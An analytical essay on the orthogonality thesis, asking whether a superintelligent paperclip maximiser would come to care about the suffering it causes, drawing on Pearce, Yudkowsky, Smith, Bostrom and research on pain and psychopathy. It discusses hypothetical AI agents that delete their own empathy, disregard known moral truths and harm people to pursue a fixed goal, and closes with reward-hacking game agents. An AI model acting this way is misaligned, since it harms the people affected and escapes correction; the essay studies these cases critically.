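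1. An agent that knows everything about the world knows what agony feels like.
2. Any agent that knows what agony feels like is moved to stop it, whoever is in agony.
3. So an agent that causes agony to make paperclips has failed to understand something about the world.

If this argument works, indifference to suffering is a kind of ignorance, and we should expect a more intelligent agent to be less indifferent. The argument would also cover much of what premise 4 is needed for, because the knowledge would itself motivate the agent.

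### Two kinds of superintelligence

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, accepts that a callously indifferent superintelligence is not obviously incoherent, and that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. But he thinks we should judge a mind by how adequately it represents the world, including how experiences feel to those who have them.

Pearce therefore describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with six abilities. It combines scattered information into a single experienced scene, has a unified self, reads other minds, tells what matters from what is trivial, finds its way around many different states of consciousness, and is good at the logic and mathematics that IQ tests measure. He thinks faster computers clearly improve only the last of these. Including the ability to tell what matters is suspicious because it puts part of the conclusion into the definition.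 If suffering matters, an agent that doesn't recognise this fails to qualify, however clever it is.

Pearce models such a mind on mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel a stab of pain when they see someone get hurt. He argues that a superintelligence with a more general version of this ability couldn't wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel each victim's pain as its own. But an agent could also stop that pain by deleting the ability. Take a maximiser that gives no weight to other people's pain but would give up 50 paperclips to avoid a day of its own. If it had to feel everything the neighbours felt, it would choose Plan B, but it would do even better by its own standards if it deleted the ability and then chose Plan A. It would still have the factory, though Pearce could reply that it would no longer be a full-spectrum superintelligence.

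Pearce contrasts this mind with a philosophical zombie, which behaves intelligently without experiencing anything. Someone could program such a machine to fill the universe with bliss or with misery, and it would not understand the significance of what it was doing. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) adds that it couldn't even know that it was a zombie. He compares calling it generally intelligent to calling someone intelligent who could never grasp basic arithmetic. He thinks all ordinary digital computers are zombies and always will be, because unified experience depends on quantum effects in the brain, though he admits that this is not a mainstream view.

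He still held this position when he spoke to William Joy in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025). He said that experiencing pain and pleasure "discloses the world's inbuilt metric" of value, that unfeeling machines are "invincibly ignorant" of how bad suffering is, and that this runs counter to the orthogonality thesis.

Pearce's view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis less than it seems to. The usual paperclip maximiser feels nothing, so on his view it will never learn what agony is like, and premise 3 is false of it. In another LessWrong discussion, Pearce said that he struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but that if one is feasible, the thesis is most likely true of such agents. He also does not now think that machines need feelings to be formidable. In 2026 he wrote that he was very cautious about setting upper limits on what unfeeling machines could do,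 since the chess program Stockfish already beats everyone without experiencing anything.

The blog Qualia Computing reprinted the central passage of Pearce's 2012 essay as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* In the exchange below it, G Gordon Worley III objected that the argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery it uses to model itself. Without that assumption, he saw no reason to expect empathy. A defender of Pearce replied that an unfeeling AI might take over the world but would be unable to explore the many kinds of experience. On this account, Pearce is offering a broader idea of intelligence, not a reason to stop worrying about unfeeling machines. That position is sensible, but it abandons the claim that *any* capable enough agent would give up its goal because of the suffering it causes.

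Pearce's argument applies directly only to a maximiser that can feel or later becomes able to. He asked in the thread how an agent could discover agony, which he considers one of the most fundamental facts about the natural world, and leave its utility function unchanged.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that the agent chooses every action, including changes to its own code, by how many paperclips it expects to result. Learning about pain helps it predict who will scream and who will call the police, but nothing in this procedure makes it rank outcomes differently. Yudkowsky said that for Pearce to be right, there has to be "some stage at which a fact grabs control of a mind", regardless of how the mind otherwise works.

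Yudkowsky also denied that the maximiser would lack any knowledge. He argued that it could work out exactly how much Pearce wants to be happy, and why he writes papers about how indescribable happiness is, without being happy itself. For him, knowing something means narrowing down the ways the world might be, so an agent that nothing about pain could surprise has nothing left to learn about it.

Yudkowsky offers an explanation for why it seems that anyone who understood happiness would want it. He says the felt pull of happiness is an instruction in our own brains, roughly "do this again". We can't see by introspection that it is an instruction, so it looks like a quality of happiness that any mind would respond to. When we imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, we use our own brain, so we include the instruction without noticing and the imagined mind obeys it. Yudkowsky said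 he had held a view like Pearce's after reading him as a teenager, and had rejected it in 2003 when he arrived at this explanation.

This account of what the agent would do is hard to fault, because we can follow each step of the procedure and see that none depends on what pain is like. The claim about knowledge is less secure. whowhowho objected that an agent could learn that a certain stimulus produces a certain response and still not know that pain *hurts*. Yudkowsky also offered no experimental evidence for the theory about instructions, which is a hypothesis about the brain. But his argument requires only that something like it could be true, a possibility Pearce has to rule out.

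Pearce also claimed that highly social minds would understand the maximiser better than it understood them. Another participant replied with a story in which a traveller finds dozens of villagers making paperclips by hand. The maximiser explains that it is the village therapist. It is useless with machinery, so it gives people good advice about their personal problems in exchange for paperclips. This maximiser understands people very well, at least in the way a therapist needs to, but it still wants only paperclips.

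ArisKatsaris suspected that the two sides were using "understand" in different senses. whowhowho had said that to understand suffering empathically is to suffer along with someone. An agent that understood suffering in that sense would naturally mind it, but we have no reason to think that every capable agent would come to understand it that way. If understanding suffering only means being able to predict and explain it, a capable agent probably would understand it, but we have no reason to think it would then care. Pearce needs a single sense of the word in which every capable agent must come to understand suffering and must be moved by that understanding.

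He said that to understand what it is like to be a bat, you have to know what echolocation feels like, and that someone can accept this without believing in moral facts. That is a reasonable meaning of "understanding". But knowing how echolocation feels wouldn't make anyone want to hunt moths, so if knowing how agony feels would make everyone want to prevent it, that must be because of something special about agony.

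### Whether we would have to love paperclips

One participant parodied Pearce's remark about torture by saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips "simply hasn't understood the ineffable appeal of paperclipping". Others developed this into an argument by imagining an agent that experienced paperclips as wonderful. If fully understanding an experience means being moved as its owner is moved, we couldn't understand this agent without wanting to make paperclips too. But hardly anyone thinks that we would be missing a truth about the value of paperclips if we weren't moved, so they argued that the maximiser needn't be missing one about pain either. Someone mentioned obsessive-compulsive disorder to show that such experiences aren't far-fetched.

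Pearce had already described a thought experiment that suggests an answer. We could probably make someone love paperclips above everything else by using implanted electrodes, conditioning and indoctrination. His love would depend on connections between the thinking parts of his brain and the parts that produce pleasure and pain. If we then cut those connections, or gave him drugs that block dopamine and the brain's opioids, paperclips would stop seeming valuable to him. Pearce concludes that their value had only ever come from pleasure. Agony is different because its badness doesn't come from anything else.

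This is quite a good answer to the parody. It implies that someone who fully understood the paperclip lover would be moved to care about his pleasure, but not about paperclips. We might even offer him the same pleasure without the paperclips. Pearce added that he had seen no evidence that a felt sense of value could exist without any connection to pleasure or pain. In the interview with Joy, he said that we can just as easily conceive of an agent that wants as few paperclips as possible, but that life on another planet couldn't evolve with pleasure and pain reversed.

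This argument doesn't apply to the maximiser, though. Yudkowsky's agent gets no pleasure from paperclips, and they never seemed valuable to it, so no surgery could make it see that their value came from pleasure. The point about evolution also helps less than it seems to. Creatures that enjoyed injuries and hated food would die young, so natural selection would prevent such a reversal even if the badness of pain were entirely a fact about how creatures respond to it.

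Another participant in the thread separated two claims that this exchange had conflated, both of which Pearce's argument requires. The first is that it is impossible to feel anguish without wanting it to stop. The second is that an agent must undergo a state to know all the facts about it.

### Whether one can feel pain and not mind

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), imagined a man whose pain feels just like ours but has different causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. If such a man is possible, someone could know exactly what pain feels like and be unmoved even by his own. But being able to describe him doesn't prove that he is possible. Some philosophers would say that a state with none of the usual effects isn't pain. Lewis himself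 counted it as pain because it is the same state that makes most other people groan and try to escape.

A few people with brain damage come close to Lewis's madman. In 1928 the physicians Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones anywhere on her body but hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. She never pulled her arm away with any force or tried to avoid the person doing it. They called the condition pain asymbolia. Schilder described eleven cases between 1928 and 1930, according to the German review *Pain asymbolia*, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported so far.

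Six of these were stroke patients whom Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. All six could feel and identify painful stimuli, but they didn't withdraw from them and showed either no emotion or an inappropriate one. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that they also didn't react to threatening gestures, that five ignored spoken threats, and that they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Patients with this condition sometimes say that they feel pain but don't care about it.

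According to the German review, these patients have lost the negative feeling of pain, while the earlier stages of pain processing are intact. If so, their cases don't show that the feel of pain can occur without the urge to end it, because they have a sensation that isn't unpleasant and that they don't mind, as Pearce would expect. To refute him, a patient would have to find the sensation as horrible as ever and still have no wish for it to stop, and nobody seems to have reported such a case. The patients also ignored threats, so they may have lost a more general concern for their bodies and not just a response to pain.

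Scientists also disagree about which brain damage causes asymbolia. They most often suspect damage to the insula, a fold of the brain's surface that helps sense the state of the body. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a recent review, still lists asymbolia as an occasional effect of damage there. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no study has replicated the 1988 finding, in which the damage often spread to neighbouring areas. It describes a patient who was still emotionally aware of pain after losing much of the insula on both sides, along with two other regions linked to emotion.

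Asymbolia creates a problem for Pearce's thought experiment about the paperclip lover. He argued that the value of paperclips is only borrowed, since cutting certain brain connections would make them stop seeming valuable. According to one old theory of asymbolia, a cut between similar parts of the brain makes an injury stop seeming bad. If the first cut shows that the value of paperclips is borrowed, it is hard to see why the second doesn't show the same about the badness of injury. Pearce can reply that the second cut removes the agony and not just our opinion of it, but someone could then say that the first removes the wonderful experience of paperclips.

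There is stronger evidence that pleasure and motivation can occur separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking" something from "wanting" it. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips as healthy rats do when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat greedily without showing any more sign of enjoying the food.

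Pearce himself raised this kind of evidence in the thread when he asked Yudkowsky whether a mind without motivation could feel blissfully happy, and cited heroin, which people say brings bliss without desire. Yudkowsky replied, with some hesitation, that the thought of that bliss makes people want heroin again once it has worn off. He also suspected that a being that had permanently lost all desire, even about what to think next, might not be happy in any sense we would recognise.

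Oddly, each man's argument weakened his own position. If bliss doesn't have to come with a desire for more, perhaps agony doesn't have to come with a desire for less. An agent could then know exactly what agony is like and do nothing about it. Pearce could still say that agony is bad, but he would no longer have explained why everyone who knows it is moved. Yudkowsky's theory ties the feeling closely to the motive, because it says the feeling *is* an instruction. His position holds up only because he thinks the maximiser never has to have the feeling.

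Pleasure may also be a poor guide to pain, because it is easier to imagine lying contentedly in a bath and wanting nothing than to imagine having a kidney stone and not wanting it to end. But even if Pearce is right that nobody can be in agony without wanting it to stop, that is a desire to end one's *own* agony. People in severe pain often care less about others than usual, because they can think only about the pain. To derive concern for others from this desire, Pearce relies on his view that the boundary between oneself and others is an illusion. A maximiser with no concern for itself can accept that view without changing anything it does.

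### Whether an agent has to feel pain to know about it

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's brains when they see it. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. He concluded that there are facts about experience that physical science leaves out, though he later changed his mind.

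We can tell the same story about pain. Pearce mentions SCN9A, a gene in which certain mutations leave people unable to feel pain. A neuroscientist with such a mutation might know everything science could tell her about the nerves, behaviour and screams of people who do feel pain. If a treatment gave her normal nerves and she then broke a finger, it would be natural for her to say that she hadn't known what pain was like.

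On Jackson's original view, Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red, and an unfeeling maximiser would never know the corresponding fact about pain. This supports Pearce's claim that such a machine is ignorant, but it makes premise 3 false, because the machine couldn't learn that fact however capable it was. Lewis argued that Mary gains no new information, only abilities such as recognising, remembering and imagining red. If he is right, an unfeeling maximiser could know all the facts about pain and merely be bad at imagining it. Then it wouldn't be ignorant in the way Pearce's argument requires, and it would still make paperclips. Mary's case therefore doesn't help to show, on either view, that the usual kind of maximiser would stop.

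Research on people born unable to feel pain also suggests that concern for others' pain doesn't depend on having felt it. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) found that these patients tended to underestimate other people's pain when there were no emotional cues such as a cry or a grimace. But patients who were more empathetic by temperament did better, and the researchers concluded that people don't need a normal experience of pain to empathize with someone in pain.

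A maximiser might feel pain without being designed to. A participant called Kawoomba argued that a very capable maximiser could predict what a person will do by running a program that works just as the person does. If the person feels pain, and feeling pain consists only of working that way, the program feels pain too. The program is part of the maximiser, so the maximiser feels pain, just as we say that a woman is in pain although only part of her brain produces it.

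One reply was that an agent can often predict something without copying it. Goodstein sequences are sequences of whole numbers that can grow extremely large but always end at zero. A program that worked through one and reported the last number would give the same answer as a program that printed "0", though the two would share almost no computation. Similarly, the maximiser might predict that the neighbours will call the police without simulating how they feel. But the same person thought it quite likely that a maximiser would run programs that feel, because it would have no reason to avoid them.

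Programs that can feel would not necessarily change what the maximiser does either. Someone else in the thread pointed out that they would need some influence over its planning, and a maximiser would have no reason to give them any. The same participant accepted that the maximiser might even understand that causing suffering is wrong, but compared it to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which won't change direction to avoid someone's head.

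Such programs could greatly increase the suffering. Suppose the maximiser manages the neighbours under Plan A by running ten simulations of them, each detailed enough to feel everything they feel. Plan A then causes 11,000 days of severe pain instead of 1,000. An agent with a w of 5 would give up five paperclips to prevent a day of someone's pain, and it accepted Plan A before. If it counts simulated pain, it now gives Plan A a utility of 945,000, which is less than the 990,000 it gives Plan B, so it switches. An agent with a w of 0 would keep Plan A, and its attempt to understand suffering completely would cause more of it.

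Pearce might say that a mind with pain sealed off in one of its parts doesn't really grasp it, and that the whole agent would have to feel it directly. A maximiser that expects the experience to change its goal has good reason to avoid it, and can have a sealed-off program do the feeling if it ever needs the results. It may also have a more practical reason to avoid the experience. In another post from 2026, Pearce wrote that anyone who understood suicidal despair or cluster headaches in more than an abstract way would go insane. He thinks researchers can study suffering at length only because they don't deeply understand it. If that is true, the kind of understanding that would move an agent would also make it less capable, and we shouldn't expect it to increase steadily with intelligence.

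### What psychopathy shows

The thread also discussed people who seem to understand suffering without being moved by it. One participant, shminux, said psychopaths know very well when others are in pain but don't empathise with them. Pearce answered that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit, since they never see through the illusion that they are the centre of the universe. shminux replied that psychopaths might call this deficit an advantage, and complained that Pearce was explaining away a counterexample. Who is right depends partly on whether psychopaths lack knowledge or concern, and psychologists have some evidence about this.

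Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 men in a North American prison. Trained assessors had scored the men on a standard checklist of psychopathic traits. Thirty-seven scored 30 or more (the study's threshold for high psychopathy), 44 were in the middle, and 40 scored 20 or less. The men looked at photographs of hands and feet, some in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and some in harmless ones. They had to imagine the situation happening to themselves in half of the blocks and to someone else in the other half.

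The men with high psychopathy scores showed a typical response in the brain regions usually active in such tasks, including the insula and the amygdala, when they imagined themselves in pain. Their response was atypical when they imagined someone else in pain. During this task, men who scored higher for callousness and related traits had a weaker response in the insula and amygdala. Among the men with high psychopathy, those with more of these traits also had a stronger response in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. Some of them may have enjoyed the thought of another person's pain, but a scan can't establish that because the ventral striatum is active in many other situations.

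These results fit shminux's description quite well. The men seem to know what a crushed finger would be like for them, and they can tell when a finger in a photograph belongs to someone else. The difference is in how they respond when they combine these two pieces of knowledge.

Other studies have found a less consistent pattern. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, gave a very similar task to 109 women in prison, 27 of whom scored 30 or more. The women's scores predicted how activity in different brain regions was related, but not how strongly any region responded. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports weaker responses to other people's pain in some regions and stronger responses in others.

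In one experiment that Yoder and colleagues discuss, people with psychopathy watched videos of hands hurting or caressing each other, and their brains responded less than other people's did. The gap shrank when the researchers told them to empathise. Yoder and colleagues take this and similar findings to mean that psychopaths can often understand others but don't unless something, such as a task's instructions, gives them a reason to.

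An instruction to empathise contains no information about pain, so if it alone changes the response, the participants must already have known what they needed to know. Pearce could reply that understanding is something a person does at a particular moment, and that when psychopaths do it, they respond more like everyone else. But a response in a scanner isn't concern, so to support Pearce, a study would have to find that psychopaths who had vividly imagined someone's pain then went out of their way to prevent it. Neither scanning study tested that.

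Researchers have also asked whether psychopaths know right from wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders about acts that hurt someone and acts that only break a convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking wouldn't. The psychopaths unexpectedly treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair suggested that they were trying to show how much they had reformed.

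In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to get round this problem by testing 109 inmates with a version of the task that made it harder to give the right answer by condemning everything. The inmates' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they told the two kinds of act apart, though scores for some individual traits did. Maaike Cima and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2010 with dilemmas about harming one person to save several. In their paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, they reported that psychopaths' judgments followed the same pattern as those of healthy people and other offenders.

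That title is a little too strong. Someone can learn which acts other people call wrong without judging them wrong, as an atheist can learn which acts are sins. Researchers can't easily tell the difference with a questionnaire, so these studies don't prove that psychopaths have all the moral knowledge other people have. But the studies do make it unlikely that psychopaths behave as they do because they don't know what pain is like. Most psychopaths have burned a hand or broken a bone, and they know that such injuries hurt other people too. Some of them still hurt people, even though they have more first-hand knowledge of suffering than an unfeeling maximiser would ever have.

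## Whether moral knowledge would override a terminal goal

An agent could know exactly what its neighbours' pain is like without knowing that causing it is wrong. Suppose the maximiser also learns, from reading all the moral philosophy there is, that it ought not to open the factory. According to premise 4, this knowledge would motivate it strongly enough to override its terminal goal.

### Häggström's three conditions

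Häggström says three things would all have to be true for a superintelligent agent to become moral by itself. The first is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. The second is knowability, the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truths. The third is moral internalism, which philosophers usually take to mean that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby at least somewhat motivated not to do it. In Häggström's stronger version, an agent that knows the moral truth is compelled to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, though he doesn't rule it out.

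Each of the three can hold without the others. There might be moral truths that no mind could ever discover. If right and wrong were just whatever the local people approved of, realism would be false, but a visitor could still learn right from wrong by taking a survey. Internalism doesn't require realism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation* mentions, some philosophers think that moral judgements express attitudes such as desires. That would explain why the judgements motivate, even if there were no moral facts. And many realists think that someone could know an act is wrong and not care.

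In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) reports how specialists in the nature of morality answered a 2020 survey. About 65% accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its denial, externalism. If the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would accept both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower.

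Even if all three conditions hold, suffering might not stop the maximiser, because that depends on what the moral truths are. If they consisted of the Ten Commandments, one of Häggström's examples, the maximiser would have to stop killing people but might not have to stop hurting animals. If they required as much pleasure as possible, the maximiser might turn us all into a material that feels more pleasure per kilogram than a human brain. Bostrom considered this possibility in 2014 and suggested letting such a machine have nearly the whole universe as long as it left us the Milky Way. Premises 1 and 2 are needed to supply the moral truth that the agent is supposed to discover.

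### The argument from great intelligence

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) starts from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if this man were fully rational, he would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and would start caring about pain on Tuesdays. Likewise, an agent millions of times smarter than John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal accordingly.

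Bentham's Bulldog thinks it proves little that we can easily imagine a brilliant maximiser that never gives up its goal because of the suffering it causes. We can also imagine an agent that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, but nobody expects a superintelligence to reject evolution, because its general ability to reason would lead it to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the same ability should lead it to the truth about morality. Moral facts can't be seen or touched, but neither can the facts of calculus, which it would have to know to take over the world, or the fact that there can't be a married bachelor, which it would also know.

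The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that a maximiser would master human moral philosophy to deceive us but never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

The comparison with calculus is imperfect because a maximiser that got calculus wrong would build factories that collapsed, whereas a mistake about whether poisoning people is wrong would not make any of its predictions fail. To predict what people will do, it needs to know what they *believe* about right and wrong, not whether those beliefs are true. It might still discover the moral truth as a by-product of being good at reasoning, as humans discovered mathematics that never helped anyone survive. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about evolution, which selected us for reproduction but gave us enough general intelligence to see what is wrong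 with being indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays.

One commenter doubted that reasoning alone would lead the agent to moral truth. The commenter compared the possible systems of belief to a giant spider's web with many centres, each a coherent view of the world. Reasoning leads an agent along a strand towards one of the centres, but nothing marks which one is true. An agent that started with strange beliefs could become perfectly coherent and still be wrong about morality. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can reveal deep new truths as well as tidy up what we already believe.

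Another commenter imagined an AI that can discover which norms are true, but whose programmers forgot to make it follow them. It would know what it ought to do and still do bad things. The commenter said that the claim that moral truths motivate is a separate premise from the claim that they are true, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed.

Bentham's Bulldog supports the extra premise with the Tuesday case, arguing that a fully rational man would lose his indifference even if none of his other desires opposed it. But as someone pointed out in reply, Parfit's man already knows everything relevant. If he is irrational, that supports premise 1, but the case if anything counts against premise 4, because his knowledge doesn't move him.

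Bentham's Bulldog thinks moral realism is about 85% likely to be true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. The essay raises the first figure to 92.5% by arguing that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we may as well act as though it were true. Commenters objected that things could still matter if realism were false. Even if they were wrong, the wager would only give us a reason to act as though realism were true, without making it more likely that there are moral truths for a machine to find.

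A later forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, makes a similar argument in six steps, and its author is more candid about where it might fail. The author distinguishes two claims about a rational agent that judges an act to be wrong. The stronger claim is that the agent has a decisive reason not to do it, and the weaker is that the agent has only some motivation not to, which other motives could outweigh. The author admits that the weaker claim doesn't guarantee that a perfectly rational agent will be moral.

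### How strong a motive moral judgement brings

Weak internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive, and strong internalism is the view that this motive is decisive. In the example of the two plans, the maximiser chooses Plan B only if w, the most paperclips it would give up to prevent a day of pain, is greater than 10. According to weak internalism, a maximiser that sincerely judges Plan A to be wrong has a w above 0. If the judgement raises w to 3, the maximiser still chooses Plan A. It would fit a filter to the chimney if that meant giving up only two paperclips for each day of pain prevented, but not if it meant giving up four.

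Weak internalism would therefore rule out a pure paperclip maximiser that makes sincere moral judgements, but this might do very little to protect the people around the machine. Premise 4 requires a much stronger motive. Many internalists don't believe that moral judgements always provide one that strong, since people often do things they think are wrong. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this is weakness of will, and that a fully rational machine wouldn't suffer from it.

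Even weak internalism is controversial. The American philosopher David Brink, a moral realist, argued against it using the example of the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. If such a person is possible, moral judgements don't necessarily motivate the people who make them, and whether they do depends on what else those people want.

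Internalists usually reply that the amoralist doesn't really judge anything to be wrong. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so that by "wrong" they mean only what other people call wrong. Shambhavi Shankar instead defends internalism by distinguishing being motivated to do something from doing it. She argues that the amoralist shows at most that people can fail to act on a moral motive, not that they can lack one. This may save weak internalism, but not premise 4, which is about what the agent does.

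### Whether fully rational agents would want the same things

The philosopher Michael Smith tried to explain how moral judgements could be about objective facts and still motivate people. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that to judge an act right is, roughly, to believe that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. A fully rational person, in his sense, has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that are as coherent as possible. Someone who judges an act right but has no desire to do it is irrational by their own standards. Smith could therefore allow that depression or weakness of will sometimes stops a moral judgement from motivating someone.

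Smith also objected to externalism. When good people change their minds about which party deserves their vote, they usually become motivated to vote for it. Externalists have to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought such a desire would make people care about rightness itself instead of the people their actions affect, and he called this a fetish. It is debatable whether this describes good people fairly. But the forgetful programmers left this general desire out of their machine, and Smith's objection doesn't show that every machine must have something better in its place.

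On Smith's account, moral facts are objective only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. Otherwise two fully rational people could want different things in the same situation, and there would be no single fact about what is right. Smith thought convergence was plausible, partly because people have come to agree about moral questions that used to divide them.

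The maximiser is a difficult case for this claim. Smith thinks we make our desires more coherent partly by finding general desires that explain and justify our particular ones. For example, someone who wants to help a beggar and a refugee may realise that she wants to relieve suffering wherever it occurs. But the maximiser's only terminal desire is already completely general. If it has no false beliefs and still wants only paperclips, either it is fully rational and the convergence claim is false, or it is making a mistake that nobody has identified. If it is fully rational, Smith's account implies that there are no objective moral facts for it to discover.

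Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. These paths can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but they all end at the same place if the Tall Order is true. There could also be a limited number of end points, some much better for us than others, and an agent's starting goal might determine which one it reached. Agreement among people would be weak evidence about which possibility is right, because people all start with quite similar goals.

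### A stronger desire

Bostrom points out that even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them. Suppose the belief that Plan A is wrong creates a motive of some fixed strength, which for one maximiser amounts to a w of 16. This agent switches to Plan B. A second maximiser wants paperclips twice as much, so the same motive amounts to a w of only 8, and it sticks with Plan A. To rule this out, the moral motive would have to be stronger than any competing desire, however the agent is built, and it is hard to see what could make that true.

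Häggström thinks one of the closest human approximations to a maximiser's dedication is that of a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. The addict may know this is wrong, and even feel terrible about it, but still take the money.

Bentham's Bulldog answers Bostrom that engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing desires into them, so they can't simply install an overriding desire for paperclips. But training might produce a very strong desire by accident, and the orthogonality thesis only requires that such an agent is possible. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people overcome deep-seated instincts by thinking about them, for example when they stop condemning an act that merely disgusts them. People do this, but they usually still care about something else, such as whether the act harms anyone, and come to see that their disgust is a poor guide to it. The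 maximiser has no other concern that could lead it to correct its goal.

A commentator in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, struggles to imagine Bostrom's alien agent with no beliefs or desires. The commentator finds it harder to refute Bostrom's suggestion that a very intelligent agent might never acquire beliefs that motivate by themselves. Bostrom only has to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee that superintelligent machines would acquire true moral beliefs, not that they never would.

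### What internalism guarantees

Dung makes his case harder to defend by assuming that moral realism is true, that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and that moral judgements necessarily motivate everyone who makes them. He notes that many internalists make the weaker claim that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligent machine might be neither.

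Even with these assumptions, Dung thinks the argument misunderstands internalism. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that moral judgements will cause people to behave better. Nobody counts as a champion without having won something, but we can't make a runner win by calling her a champion. Similarly, if judging an act wrong requires being motivated to avoid it, that requirement doesn't create the motivation in someone who lacks it.

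Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent advice without caring about morality at all. They deny only that this professor would be making sincere moral judgements. Internalism is likewise compatible with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, turns everyone into paperclips. It implies that the machine's statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

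If a superintelligence knows the moral truths, as Dung assumes, then internalism does imply that it is motivated by them. But the argument is convincing only if we understand "know" in two different ways. A superintelligence would plausibly know the moral truths in the sense that it could answer any moral question correctly. The claim that moral knowledge always motivates is plausible if we count only sincere judgements, which on this view are sincere partly because they motivate. A maximiser could answer every moral question correctly without making any sincere moral judgements.

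Defenders of the argument would have to show that intelligence leads to sincere moral judgements and not just to correct answers to moral questions. A moral realist might say that an agent with only the correct answers is missing an important truth, because it knows that people say pain matters but doesn't grasp that it *does* matter. That may be so, but missing this truth wouldn't make the agent any worse at predicting people's behaviour or running a factory.

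### Whether concern for others comes with intelligence

Premise 4 could still be true in practice if agents couldn't become very intelligent without also coming to care about others. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, removing either ability would damage the other, whereas engineers who had added ethics to a finished intelligence could take it out again without making the system less intelligent.

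Some of Railton's evidence comes from children. Babies learn to predict people much as they learn to predict objects, and to do it well they have to represent how things are for other people, not just for themselves. By the age of three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton also points out that psychopaths are far from perfectly rational, since they have serious problems with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves.

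Manipulative people who don't have these problems can be very successful, but Railton argues that they exploit knowledge-sharing communities that they couldn't build themselves. He compares this to self-driving cars, which would learn to handle far more situations if they shared their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage over the others.

Dung replies that this confuses moral ability with moral motivation. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still not want to do it. In a short summary of his paper, Dung relies on goal-content integrity, the idea that an agent usually has no reason, given what it wants, to start wanting something else.

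This isn't quite fair to Railton, who is interested in more than moral reasoning. He describes a machine that models other people's goals and gives those goals weight for their own sake when it decides what to do, so its w would be above 0. But his evidence supports the claim about modelling much better than the claim about weight. A thousand copies of the maximiser could share everything they learned, because they would all want the same thing. They would form an excellent community of inquirers without caring about the people around them.

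People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, and Dung considers why a machine might be different. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since people go on hunger strike, although they do it for something else they care about. He also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as it can under a rule that engineers choose, and it can become very good at this even if the rule is bad. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles indefinitely, collecting rewards without playing the game as intended.

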